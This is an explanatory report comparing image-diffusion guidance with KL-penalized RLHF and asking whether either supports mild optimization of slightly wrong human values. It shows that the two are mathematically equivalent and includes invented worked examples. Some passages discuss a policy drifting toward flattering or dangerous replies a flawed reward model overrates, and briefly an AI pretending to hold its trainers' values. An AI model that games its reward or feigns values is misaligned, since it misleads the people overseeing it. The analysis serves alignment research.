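# Optimization against a learned prior: image guidance, KL penalties and mild optimization of human values

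## What is being compared, and what has it to do with human values?

Optimization against a learned prior is a family of machine learning methods that combine an objective with a learned prior. The objective scores how well an output does what someone asked for. The prior is a model that has learned from many examples how probable an image, a text or an action is, independently of the objective. The objective pushes outputs toward high scores, the prior keeps them similar to the examples, and a chosen weight sets how much each counts.

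People who make pictures with image generators use a method of this kind called guidance. Developers of chatbots use another, reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty. The two methods were developed in different fields and their mathematics looks different, but they share a practical problem. If the objective counts for too little, the output ignores the request, and if it counts for too much, the output gets an excellent score but looks or reads badly.

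Writers on the risks of advanced AI became interested in the resemblance because of an older worry, that an AI system with almost the right values and a great deal of power would produce a future worth almost nothing. If a prior can keep an image generator from ruining its pictures in pursuit of a score, perhaps something similar could keep a powerful system from ruining the world in pursuit of slightly wrong values. The general name for this hope is mild optimization: pursuing an objective while deliberately stopping short of its maximum. (The best-known design is the quantilizer, an agent that samples at random from the best-scoring fraction of what its prior would do.)

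### Image generators and guidance

A generative model produces new examples resembling the ones it learned from. For example, a model trained on many photographs of faces produces faces of people who do not exist. To do this, it has to learn, at least implicitly, a probability distribution over images, which is called the learned prior. Under this distribution, images that look like photographs are probable and television static is extremely improbable.

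Most generative models for images are now diffusion models. Developers take real images, add random noise in many small steps until only noise remains, and train a neural network to reverse the process. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time, until a clean image is left. An older design, the generative adversarial network (GAN), consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator estimates how likely an image is to be a real photograph rather than the generator's work.

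A classifier works in the other direction, taking an image and returning a probability for each label on a list, say 0.97 for "dog" and 0.02 for "fox". It can be very accurate on photographs and still give a label high probability for an image that resembles nothing, because its training included no such images and so did not correct its scores for them.

Activation maximization searches for the input that maximizes one output of a network, such as a classifier's "dog" output. The search starts from noise, computes which small change to each pixel would raise the output, makes that change, and repeats. Nothing in this process favours realistic images, so without a prior the result is typically a dense texture of dog-like fragments. The classifier scores this image as a dog with near certainty, although nobody would mistake it for a photograph of one.

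Guidance puts the classifier and the generative model together. In its original form, classifier guidance, the diffusion model removes noise as usual, and at each step the program also computes which small change would raise the classifier's probability for the label the user asked for. It adds that change to the step, multiplied by a number called the guidance scale, written *w*. At *w* = 0 the classifier has no effect, and the model produces whatever it would have produced anyway. As *w* grows, the classifier counts for more. (Here *w* counts from a prior with no label built in. Papers that start from a model which already takes the label into account report a number lower by one.)

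### Language models and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A language model is a policy in this sense. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next fragment of a word, and a reply is a sequence of these actions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, begins with a model that has already learned to write plausible text. People compare pairs of its replies and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any reply a score predicting how much people would like it. They then train the first model, called the policy, to write replies that score higher.

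Training optimizes a proxy reward, the score given by the reward model. This can differ from the true value, which is what people want from the reply. The reward model learned from a limited set of comparisons, so it will overrate some replies, perhaps because they are long or flatter the reader. A policy under strong pressure to raise its reward tends to drift toward those replies. Past some point, more proxy reward brings less true value, and the range beyond that point is called overoptimization.

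Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, usually the model as it was before training on reward began. It is the learned prior of this procedure. The distance in the penalty is KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new policy π and a reference policy π₀ it is

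$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible replies *x*. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a question has only two possible replies, one plain and one flattering, and the reference policy gives the plain reply 90 percent of the time and the flattering reply 10 percent of the time. A new policy that gives each reply half the time has a divergence from the reference of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. A policy that always flatters has a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30 nats. If the reference policy never flattered, any policy that sometimes did would have infinite divergence from it. The divergence also depends on direction. Measured from the reference policy to the even mixture, it is about 0.37 nats.

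Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β is the KL penalty weight. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. Suppose the reward model has a flaw and gives the flattering reply 1 and the plain reply 0. The three policies then come out like this:

| Policy | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Score at β = 1 | Score at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
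| Same as the reference | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Even mixture | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| Always flatters | 1.00 | 2.30 | −1.30 | 0.77 |

Leaving the policy unchanged scores highest of the three options at β = 1, and always flattering scores highest at β = 0.1, although the reward model is the same in both columns. If any mixture is allowed, the best policy flatters about 23 percent of the time at β = 1 and almost always at β = 0.1. So the penalty can limit the damage from a flawed reward without anyone finding the flaw, but it would hold back the rare reply just as much if that reply were the better one.

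Optimization pressure is a convenient name, in either field, for how heavily the objective is weighted relative to the prior. One can measure it by *w*, by 1/β, or by the policy's final KL divergence from the prior. A single formula, which multiplies the prior by an exponential of the objective, connects these measures.

### The fragility of value

The worry about almost-right values goes back to *Value is Fragile* (Read the Sequences, 2009), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. He argues that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He says that a good future could be very alien, but he fears a dull future.

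Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values, but without the desire to avoid repetition, might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, of love or of having helped a friend, without caring whether any of these things happened, would arrange to have only the feelings. A third mind might make real discoveries with no consciousness to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether that is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value.

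Yudkowsky also argues that such a mind would not notice a mistake, because it has made none by its own standards. In his account, human boredom is a particular product of evolution, and most possible maximizers would explore only as long as exploring was worthwhile, then settle on the best option they had found and repeat it.

Three claims need to be distinguished. The first is that two minds with slightly different initial desires would arrive at the same values if they reflected for long enough. The second is that value is fragile, meaning that a future optimized very hard for one set of values would be nearly worthless by the standards of a slightly different set. The first claim might be true and value could still be fragile, because fragility concerns what happens after the values are fixed. The third claim is that advanced AI systems will optimize that hard. If value is fragile but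 this third claim is false, a nearly worthless future doesn't follow.

Value fragility, as the term is used from here on, is the claim that slightly wrong values, *strongly optimized*, lead to outcomes of almost no worth. The strength of the optimization is the part of this claim that matters for guidance and KL penalties. The usual explanation for value fragility is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Two scores can agree well in ordinary cases. A very powerful search covers a much larger space, most of it far from ordinary, where the scores may no longer agree, and then we can infer little about an option's second score from the fact that it maximizes the first. An assistant with a slightly skewed idea of helpfulness would probably answer everyday questions much as a properly helpful one would, but its choices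 could differ more if it had vastly more options.

This explanation has limits. If the values are very different, the outcome can be bad without intense optimization. For example, a mind that cares only about paperclips would do little for people even if it optimized mildly. Other differences are harmless at any intensity. A paperclip maximizer would fulfil someone's wish that at least one paperclip exist, and a person who cares mainly about preventing suffering might not much mind an empty universe. Whether value is fragile therefore depends on which errors the values contain and what sort of system acts on them. With the same flawed values, value could be fragile under a maximizer but fairly robust under a mild optimizer.

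### The dispute over generated faces

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists the gaps in the standard argument that advanced AI threatens human existence. Value fragility supports the middle step of that argument, from "AI systems will have goals" to "their goals will be bad enough to make the future worthless".

Grace objected that Yudkowsky's examples all delete something. They show that value is lost when one of its components is set to zero, which tells us little about smaller errors. By the same reasoning, one could call human faces fragile because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but machine learning systems that learn from photographs hardly ever do. Grace displayed eight GAN-generated faces from the website This Person Does Not Exist and said she had not picked out the good ones.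 Almost none of the faces she had seen on the site were grossly abnormal, though she recalled one made of neon green goo. She suggested that omitting boredom is likewise a mistake people make when they try to write human values down from memory. Writing them down may have looked like the plan in 2009, but deep learning has since offered the alternative of learning them from data.

Grace also argues in the same essay that human values occupy a region rather than a point, because they differ from person to person. Leaving the future to an AI system with values inside that region would be no worse in expectation than leaving it to some other human. It then matters how far the learned values land from the intended ones, and how far is too far. Grace expects the distance to be small and to shrink with more data. She makes an exception for a system that pretends to have the values its trainers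 want, because its real values could be almost anything.

The face analogy is good evidence that a network can learn an intricate concept from examples, including parts that nobody thought to write down, and that its remaining errors look more like small blemishes than missing facial features. It is much weaker evidence about strong optimization, because the generator was producing typical faces rather than searching for the best or most facelike one.

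Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, took up this point in the discussion of Grace's essay. The network has a part that scores how facelike an image is. Soares argued that the image with the highest possible score would not look human. He thought an AI system powerful enough to reshape the world to suit its values would be much more like a search for that image than like a face generator.

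The commenter cfoster0 answered that nobody uses GANs that way. Others added that the best image generators work in large part because they sample from the distribution of images that fit a request, rather than searching for the image that fits it most. If future AI systems plan in a similar way, the maximally facelike image illustrates a method that engineers have already learned to avoid. Defenders of Soares replied that people's choice not to run the destructive search on faces shows little about systems meant to beat human performance. The usual way to get such systems, they said, is reinforcement learning, which optimizes a score directly.

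At this stage the two camps were mostly describing different systems, but an example about essays brought them closer. One commenter argued that someone who wants a very good essay has little use for a typical human one and mainly needs a reliable way to tell which essays are good. His opponent replied that a judge of essays cannot write one, just as a discriminator alone cannot produce a decent face. Getting a good essay means sampling from the distribution of good essays, which takes both the judge and a model of how people write.

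The commenter who had brought up essays then made the comparison central to this report. He wrote that guiding a diffusion model with a classifier does apply optimization pressure toward facelike images, but that this pressure is balanced against distance from the prior and need not mean maximization. For essays, the equivalent would be RLHF on a score for essay quality, with a KL penalty to keep the text close to ordinary writing. He agreed that staying close to the prior keeps images realistic and that removing this restraint produces nightmarish ones.

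This was a concession from Soares's side of the argument, though its author thought it a limited one. He believed the same restraint would fail for a system that makes plans, partly because it gives up quality to keep outputs typical and partly because it would apply to plans and not to their results. Still, the concession improved the discussion by moving it away from whether a face generator "really" optimizes, which had been largely a quarrel over a word, to how much pressure an objective can exert against a prior before things go wrong. People can measure that in both images and text.

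### The argument from the parallel

Nobody in that exchange set out the hopeful reading step by step. The argument goes from a result about pictures to a claim about values by comparing the two methods, and this takes more steps than one might expect. They are roughly as follows.

1. Guidance in a diffusion model and RLHF with a KL penalty are alike in the ways that matter. Each weighs a learned objective against a learned prior, and one number sets the balance.
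2. In image generation a middle setting works well. The pictures fit the request better than unguided ones would and still look real, even though the classifier has flaws and the image with the highest score would be nonsense.
3. The middle setting works because the prior keeps the system away from outputs that the objective badly overrates. The same reason applies to the replies of a language model and to the actions of an agent in the world.
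4. Slightly wrong values do their worst damage under extreme optimization and far less under moderate optimization.
5. Therefore an AI system with a learned and slightly wrong version of human values could pursue them at a middle setting, and the result could be much better than what its prior alone would bring about, without the loss of nearly everything people care about.

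## Is a guidance scale the same quantity as a KL penalty weight?

In the idealized form of the two methods, a guidance scale of *w* and a KL penalty weight of β produce the same distribution when *w* = 1/β, provided both methods start from the same prior and the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability. This is good support for the first step of the hopeful argument, that guidance and RLHF with a KL penalty are alike in the ways that matter. But the algebra holds for any reward and any prior, including terrible ones.

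### The best policy under a KL penalty

Suppose a language model can give finitely many replies *x* to some question. The reference policy gives reply *x* with probability π₀(*x*), and the reward model gives it the score *r*(*x*). Training looks for the policy π that maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

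To find the best π, rewrite *J* until only one term depends on π. Take −β outside and merge the two sums. Since *r*/β is the logarithm of exp(*r*/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}.$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities in the denominator don't generally sum to one. Call their sum *Z* and divide by it to get a proper probability distribution:

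$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

The denominator in *J* is then *Z* times π\*(*x*), and separating out the logarithm of *Z* gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

*Z* depends on the reference policy, the reward and β, but not on π, so training cannot change the first term. The second term contains a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is π\*, called the tilted distribution. It is the prior multiplied by an exponential of the objective and rescaled to sum to one.

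For images, the sums become integrals, and the argument requires *Z* to be positive and finite and the average rewards and divergences involved to be finite. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) lists these conditions. In 2022, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues gave essentially this proof for language models in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They noted that an early RLHF paper had briefly mentioned the optimal policy without deriving it.

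We can check this with the flattering chatbot, which starts with a 10 percent chance of flattery. At β = 1, its tilted probability of flattery is 0.1*e*/(0.9 + 0.1*e*), or about 0.23, which matches the figure given earlier for the best mixture.

Dividing the tilted probability of one reply by that of another cancels *Z*:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{[r(a)-r(b)]/\beta}.$$

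With a KL penalty of weight β, higher reward makes up for rarity at a fixed rate. If reply *a* is a thousand times rarer than reply *b* under the reference policy, the two are equally likely under the optimal policy when the reward of *a* is higher by β ln 1000, or about 6.9β. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the optimal policy. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

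A reply with a prior probability of exactly zero stays at zero, however high its reward. But language models rarely give any text zero probability, so the penalty makes strange replies less likely without ruling them out. As β grows very large, the tilted distribution returns to the prior. As β approaches zero, it concentrates on the highest-reward outputs that have any prior probability, as *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) points out. If the prior rules nothing out, this limit is plain reward maximization, the language-model counterpart of activation maximization.

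### Guidance in the same notation

Guidance starts from Bayes' rule. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of image *x* under a diffusion model with no label built in, let *c* be the label someone asks for, and let *p*(*c*|*x*) be a classifier's probability that image *x* deserves that label. The probability of image *x* given the label is then

$$p(x\mid c) = \frac{p(x)\,p(c\mid x)}{p(c)} \;\propto\; p(x)\,p(c\mid x),$$

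where ∝ means "proportional to". The factor *p*(*c*) is the same for every image, so it only affects the rescaling. Classifier guidance raises the classifier's factor to a power:

$$p_w(x\mid c) \;\propto\; p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^w.$$

A diffusion model does not compute *p*(*x*) directly. At each step, its network estimates the gradient of ln *p*(*x*), which is the direction of change that would raise the image's log-probability fastest. Taking the gradient of the logarithm of the formula above turns the product into a sum:

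$$\nabla_x \ln p_w(x\mid c) = \nabla_x \ln p(x) + w\,\nabla_x \ln p(c\mid x).$$

The exponent *w* has become a multiplier that the program applies to the classifier's adjustment to the image at each step. At *w* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary conditional distribution, and above 1 it favours images that the classifier labels with more confidence. Dieleman (2022), in *Guidance*, compares *w* to an inverse temperature that applies to only one part of the distribution, because raising it strengthens the label's influence without changing the prior's factor.

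Bayes' rule gives no reason to set the guidance scale *w* above 1. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, did so because a scale of 1 worked poorly. They used a separate classifier to guide a diffusion model trained without labels on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At a scale of 1, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50 percent for the intended class, but the images didn't look like that class to a person. A larger scale raised the probability to nearly 100 percent and produced images that matched the class, such as convincing corgis at a scale of 10. If the classifier, the diffusion model and the sampling procedure had all been exact, a scale of 1 would have been enough. So from the beginning, people have used *w* partly to compensate for errors in the system, which the formula does not represent.

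Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the separate classifier. One of their worries was that a step along a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, a small change to an image designed to fool the classifier. Guidance might then do well on measures that rely on classifiers simply because it fools them. Their alternative is to train one network on labelled images while deleting the label at random some of the time. The network then works as a model of *p*(*x*|*c*) when it receives a label and as a model of *p*(*x*) when it does not. Bayes' rule in reverse turns the pair into an implicit classifier:

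$$p(c\mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}.$$

An image scores well on this ratio if it is much more probable with the label than without it. Substituting the ratio into the guidance formula gives

$$p_w(x\mid c) \;\propto\; p(x)\left[\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}\right]^w = p(x)^{1-w}\,p(x\mid c)^w.$$

In each denoising step, the program computes one suggested change with the label and another without it. It starts from the unlabelled suggestion and moves *w* times the difference towards the labelled one. At *w* = 1 it reaches the labelled suggestion, and above 1 it goes past it. Dieleman thinks this works much better than using an ordinary classifier because a classifier can ignore most of an image and still get the label right, whereas a generative model has to account for the whole image, which makes its gradient harder to fool. Ho and Salimans caution that the difference between two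 learned estimates need not be the gradient of any function, so the procedure may not be following an actual classifier.

They measure guidance strength relative to the conditional model *p*(*x*|*c*), which already contains one factor of *p*(*c*|*x*). A strength of 0 in their paper is therefore *w* = 1 here, and a strength of 4 is *w* = 5.

### Matching the two formulas

Now choose a particular reward for the language-model formula, the logarithm of a classifier's probability:

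$$r(x) = \ln p(c\mid x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad e^{r(x)/\beta} = p(c\mid x)^{1/\beta}.$$

With *p*(*x*) as the reference policy, the best policy under the KL penalty is proportional to *p*(*x*)*p*(*c*|*x*)^(1/β). This is the classifier guidance formula with *w* = 1/β, so a guidance scale of 5 corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.2, and a scale of 1 to a weight of 1.

Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, derives both methods this way but warns that the usual guided sampler generally matches the tilted distribution only at *w* = 1. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, use the same correspondence to guide agents' policies. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, describe a third way to reach the distribution,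 which is to draw many outputs from the prior and pick one at random, with probability proportional to exp(*r*/β) or, for images, to a power of the classifier's probability. As the number of draws grows, the distribution of the pick approaches the tilted distribution. Tilting only changes how often each possible output comes up.

The conversion depends on which model is taken as the prior. For an image generated at *w* = 5, the equivalent KL penalty weight is 0.2 relative to the model without labels, but 0.25 relative to the model with labels, which already includes one of the five factors. Relative to the model with labels, *w* = 1 applies no optimization pressure. A chatbot's reference policy is already a model of replies to the user's question, so the question is part of the prior, and the *c* in the formula has to stand for something else, such as "a person would judge this reply good".

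The condition that the reward be a log-probability matters more, because in RLHF it usually isn't one. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards is the log-odds that people prefer one reply to the other. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) show how much difference this makes. Suppose people prefer one reply to a decent standard answer 99 percent of the time, and prefer a second reply to it 99.9 percent of the time. Most readers would find both replies good and could barely tell them apart. But at β = 1, the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second reply against the first by about 10. If the reward is instead the log-probability of beating the standard answer, the factor is about 1.01.

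Wang and colleagues therefore transform the reward before training. They subtract the reward of a reference answer, convert the difference into a probability of beating that answer, and take the logarithm. The transformed reward levels off once a reply is clearly good enough. In an experiment that trained a language model to be both helpful and harmless, it did better than the raw reward at every level of KL divergence they tried. So a KL penalty on raw preference scores still gives a tilted distribution, but its 1/β is not a guidance scale in the strict sense, because it can amplify score differences that would barely change a classifier's output.

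### The KL penalty as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) uses the match with Bayes' rule to interpret RLHF. It treats the reference policy as a prior belief about what text to produce and the reward as evidence. Suppose the event "this text is what we want" has probability exp(*r*(*x*)) for text *x*. This requires that the reward never be positive, but if the reward has a maximum, we can subtract it without changing the tilted distribution. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of texts conditional on the event as π₀(*x*)exp(*r*(*x*))/*Z*, which is the tilted distribution at β = 1.

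For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, training with β = 1 aims for the original model's distribution over texts, conditioned by Bayes' rule on the text being inoffensive. Nothing else about the model's writing should change. Maximizing the reward without a penalty would instead produce a model that repeats whichever text scores highest, which Korbak and colleagues say would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect.

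On this reading, *w* = 1 is ordinary conditioning, and a larger *w* counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose a classifier gives one image a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and another 0.5. At *w* = 1, the evidence multiplies the odds of the first image against the second by 1.8. At *w* = 2 the factor is 3.24, as if two independent classifiers had produced the same probabilities, and at *w* = 10 it is about 357. Ten independent classifiers might justify that much confidence, but here the evidence comes from a single classifier, so any mistake in it is counted ten times. A *w* below 1 discounts the evidence, which is reasonable if the classifier is known to be overconfident.

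The Bayesian view helps distinguish choosing a bad target distribution from failing to reach a good one. It is less helpful for choosing β. Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers limited guidance on such settings, and the paper by Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues calls β a parameter "without a clear meaning". β = 1 does have a meaning when the reward is a calibrated log-probability, but it has no special meaning when the reward is a raw preference score, because the scale of those scores is partly a matter of convention.

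Some researchers see staying near the prior as a practical measure rather than a principled aim. In their view, the penalty keeps the policy exploring and prevents it from changing faster than the reward model can keep up. They argue that the best reply is usually preferable to a random good one, and that if people want variety, the reward should include it. Others reply that this assumes people will eventually give feedback good enough to optimize hard, and that if they never do, staying close to existing text is valuable protection. The disagreement is largely about how good rewards can get, and the algebra is compatible with either view.

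### Four replies, worked through

The tilted distribution can help at one setting and do great harm at another, as in this invented example. Someone asks a chatbot a medical question, and there are four possible replies. The dangerous reply is fluent, confident and wrong, and the reward model gives it a very high score.

| Reply | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
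| Vague | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 0.300 | 1 | 1 |
| Excellent | 0.099 | 2 | 2 |
| Dangerous | 0.001 | 8 | −10 |

Take 1/β = 0.25, which is β = 4. The multipliers exp(*r*/β) are 1, 1.284, 1.649 and 7.389. Multiplying each by its reference probability gives 0.600, 0.385, 0.163 and 0.007, which add up to *Z* = 1.156. The same steps at the other settings give these unscaled weights:

| 1/β | Vague | Decent | Excellent | Dangerous | Sum (*Z*) |
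|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.163 | 0.007 | 1.156 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.495 | 0.269 | 0.055 | 1.418 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.815 | 0.732 | 2.981 | 5.128 |

Dividing each weight by the sum of its row gives the tilted probabilities. The expected proxy reward and true value are averages under those probabilities. For example, at 1/β = 0.25 the expected true value is 0.333 × 1 + 0.141 × 2 − 0.0064 × 10, or about 0.55.

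| 1/β | Vague | Decent | Excellent | Dangerous | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.519 | 0.333 | 0.141 | 0.006 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.423 | 0.349 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 1.04 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.117 | 0.159 | 0.143 | 0.581 | 5.09 | −5.37 | 3.46 |

At 1/β = 0.25, the dangerous reply is more than six times as common as before but still rare, and the gains from better ordinary replies outweigh the damage. At 1/β = 1, it accounts for more than half of all replies. The proxy reward rises throughout, so someone watching only that number would think the last setting was by far the best.

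One can also work out where the turn comes. Write *w* for 1/β and *v*(*x*) for the true value of reply *x*. Differentiating the tilted average gives

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_w[v] = \mathbb{E}_w[v\,r] - \mathbb{E}_w[v]\,\mathbb{E}_w[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_w(v, r),$$

where all the averages are under the tilted distribution at *w*. More pressure helps as long as true value and proxy reward have a positive covariance among the replies the policy currently gives. Overoptimization starts when the covariance turns negative. Replacing *v* with *r* turns the covariance into a variance, which cannot be negative, so the expected proxy reward can never fall as the pressure rises. In the example, the covariance changes sign at about 1/β = 0.26. The policy becomes worse than the untouched reference at about 0.41, and its expected true value drops below zero at about 0.6.

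The last row of the table is ordinary conditioning in the sense of Korbak and colleagues. Subtracting 8 from every proxy reward leaves the resulting distribution unchanged and turns the rewards into a judge's log-probabilities that each reply is good. This judge is certain that the dangerous reply is good and gives the excellent one a probability of about 0.25 percent. Conditioning on the judge's approval once is enough to make the dangerous reply the most likely one, so *w* = 1 is a natural setting only if the judge is roughly right.

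### What the identity leaves open

The example has a good middle setting because its numbers were chosen to produce one. The proxy reward agrees with the true value on the three common replies. Its one large error is on a reply that the reference policy almost never gives, and that reply does limited harm. Changing any of these assumptions can change the result, even though the formula for the tilted distribution stays the same.

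Suppose the reference policy gives the dangerous reply 1 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent, with the difference taken from the excellent reply. The expected true value is then 0.38 with no pressure, and every increase in pressure lowers it, so the best choice is to apply no pressure. The same is true in the original example if the dangerous reply has a true value below about −59 instead of −10. Even the slightest pressure then lowers the expected true value, because the small rise in the chance of the dangerous reply outweighs the gains from the other replies.

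A better prior widens the safe range of 1/β, but the expected true value still drops sharply beyond that range. If the reference policy gives the dangerous reply one time in a million, 1/β = 1 works well, with an expected true value of about 1.05, but at 1/β = 2 the value is −4.43.

The identity holds whether the reward measures human values accurately, measures them backwards or consists of random numbers. Nor does *x* have to be an output. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* applies the same result to the random noise from which a generator starts. The identity therefore establishes that guidance and KL penalties aim at the same kind of distribution, but it cannot establish that a learned reward's errors are concentrated where the prior assigns little probability. The hopeful argument needs the errors to be concentrated there for human values as well as for pictures.

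This correspondence also doesn't make the settings of different systems comparable. A guidance scale of 5 is equivalent to a penalty weight β of 0.2, since one is the reciprocal of the other, but their effect depends on the spread of the rewards and on how much probability the prior gives to outputs where the reward is wrong. In the table of four replies, raising 1/β from 0.25 to 0.5 adds about 0.15 nats of KL divergence, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds more than 3 nats.

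Finally, finding the best setting in the example required the column of true values, which no optimizer has. People who use image generators avoid this problem by making pictures at several settings and looking at them. This works because they can recognize a bad picture, and because a bad picture does them almost no harm.

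## Do the methods really sample from the distribution the formula gives?

The methods usually don't sample from the tilted distribution that the formula gives. Some image methods search for the single most probable image under it instead of drawing one at random. Guidance does draw at random, but from a somewhat different distribution. Training with a KL penalty has the tilted distribution as its optimum, but normally stops before reaching it. This matters for the hopeful argument because its evidence comes from generated images, and some of what people see in them comes from the sampler rather than from the balance between objective and prior.

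### One update rule with three weights

The difference between searching and sampling is easiest to see in an older family of image methods, from before diffusion models became common. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, wrote them all as a single rule. The program starts from some image and repeatedly replaces the current image *x*ₜ with

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla \ln p(x_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \ln p(c\mid x_t) + \mathcal{N}(0, \epsilon_3^2).$$

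The first term moves the image toward a more realistic one of any kind. The second raises the classifier's probability for the label *c*. The third adds random noise with standard deviation ε₃, which keeps the program moving between different images.

The rule is adapted from Langevin sampling, a standard way to draw from a distribution when only the gradient of its log-probability is available. If the prior's weight ε₁ is a small number *s*, Langevin sampling requires a noise variance of 2*s*. The program then samples approximately from the distribution *p*(*x*)*p*(*c*|*x*)^(ε₂/ε₁), so the ratio of the objective's weight to the prior's weight is the guidance scale *w*. If the noise variance is 2*sT* instead, the program samples from that distribution raised to the power 1/*T*. As *T* falls to zero, it stops sampling and climbs to a peak. Nguyen and colleagues set the three weights separately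 because that worked better in practice.

| Weights (prior, objective, noise) | Method | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | Activation maximization with no prior | Fooling images |
| (λ, 1, 0) | Activation maximization with a simple prior | One composition, repeated |
| (*s*, *ws*, √(2*s*)) | Langevin sampling | Draws from the tilted distribution |

With weights (0, 1, 0), the search ends in the unrecognizable textures described earlier, called fooling images. With weights (λ, 1, 0), each step also shrinks the image slightly toward the average image. This amounts to a bell-shaped prior around that average, which is better than no prior but is a crude model of photographs.

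In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used the weights (λ, 1, 0) to search over codes, lists of numbers that a generator network turns into images. The generator had learned to rebuild ImageNet photographs from such codes, so most of its images had realistic colours and textures. Their method, DGN-AM, produced the most realistic images that activation maximization had achieved until then, but the images were very alike. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it repeatedly produced a close-up of a plant against a green background, much like the nine training photographs that activated the classifier most. Different random starts often led to the same composition.

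### Why one method finds a peak and the other keeps a spread

DGN-AM and a KL penalty both weigh an objective against a prior, so it may seem odd that only one of them should collapse onto a single output. The explanation is in the KL term. Splitting its logarithm turns the penalized objective into

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\big[\,r(x) + \beta \ln \pi_0(x)\,\big] + \beta H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\pi(x).$$

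The bracket scores each reply separately. If *J* contained only the bracket, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring reply, which is the most probable one under the tilted distribution. A search without noise looks for this same reply. But *J* also contains the entropy *H*, which is zero for a policy that always gives the same reply and grows as the policy spreads out. The KL penalty therefore rewards variety, much as noise spreads out the samples in Langevin sampling, and the best policy is the entire tilted distribution.

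Even a perfect prior can have a peak that is unlike its typical samples. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads. An image has many thousands of pixels, so the most probable image under a model may likewise look unlike almost all the images the model would generate.

In the earlier example of four medical replies, a search for the highest bracket would choose the vague reply at every 1/β up to about 0.69, then the decent reply up to about 0.81, and then the dangerous one. It would never choose the excellent reply. The tilted policy changes gradually with 1/β and can give any of the four replies at every setting, which isn't always safer. At 1/β = 0.75, the search gives the decent reply every time, for a true value of 1, while the tilted policy gives the dangerous reply about 19 percent of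 the time and averages about −1.2. A sampler will sometimes produce any output with appreciable probability, including bad ones that a search for the peak would skip.

### Adding a learned prior

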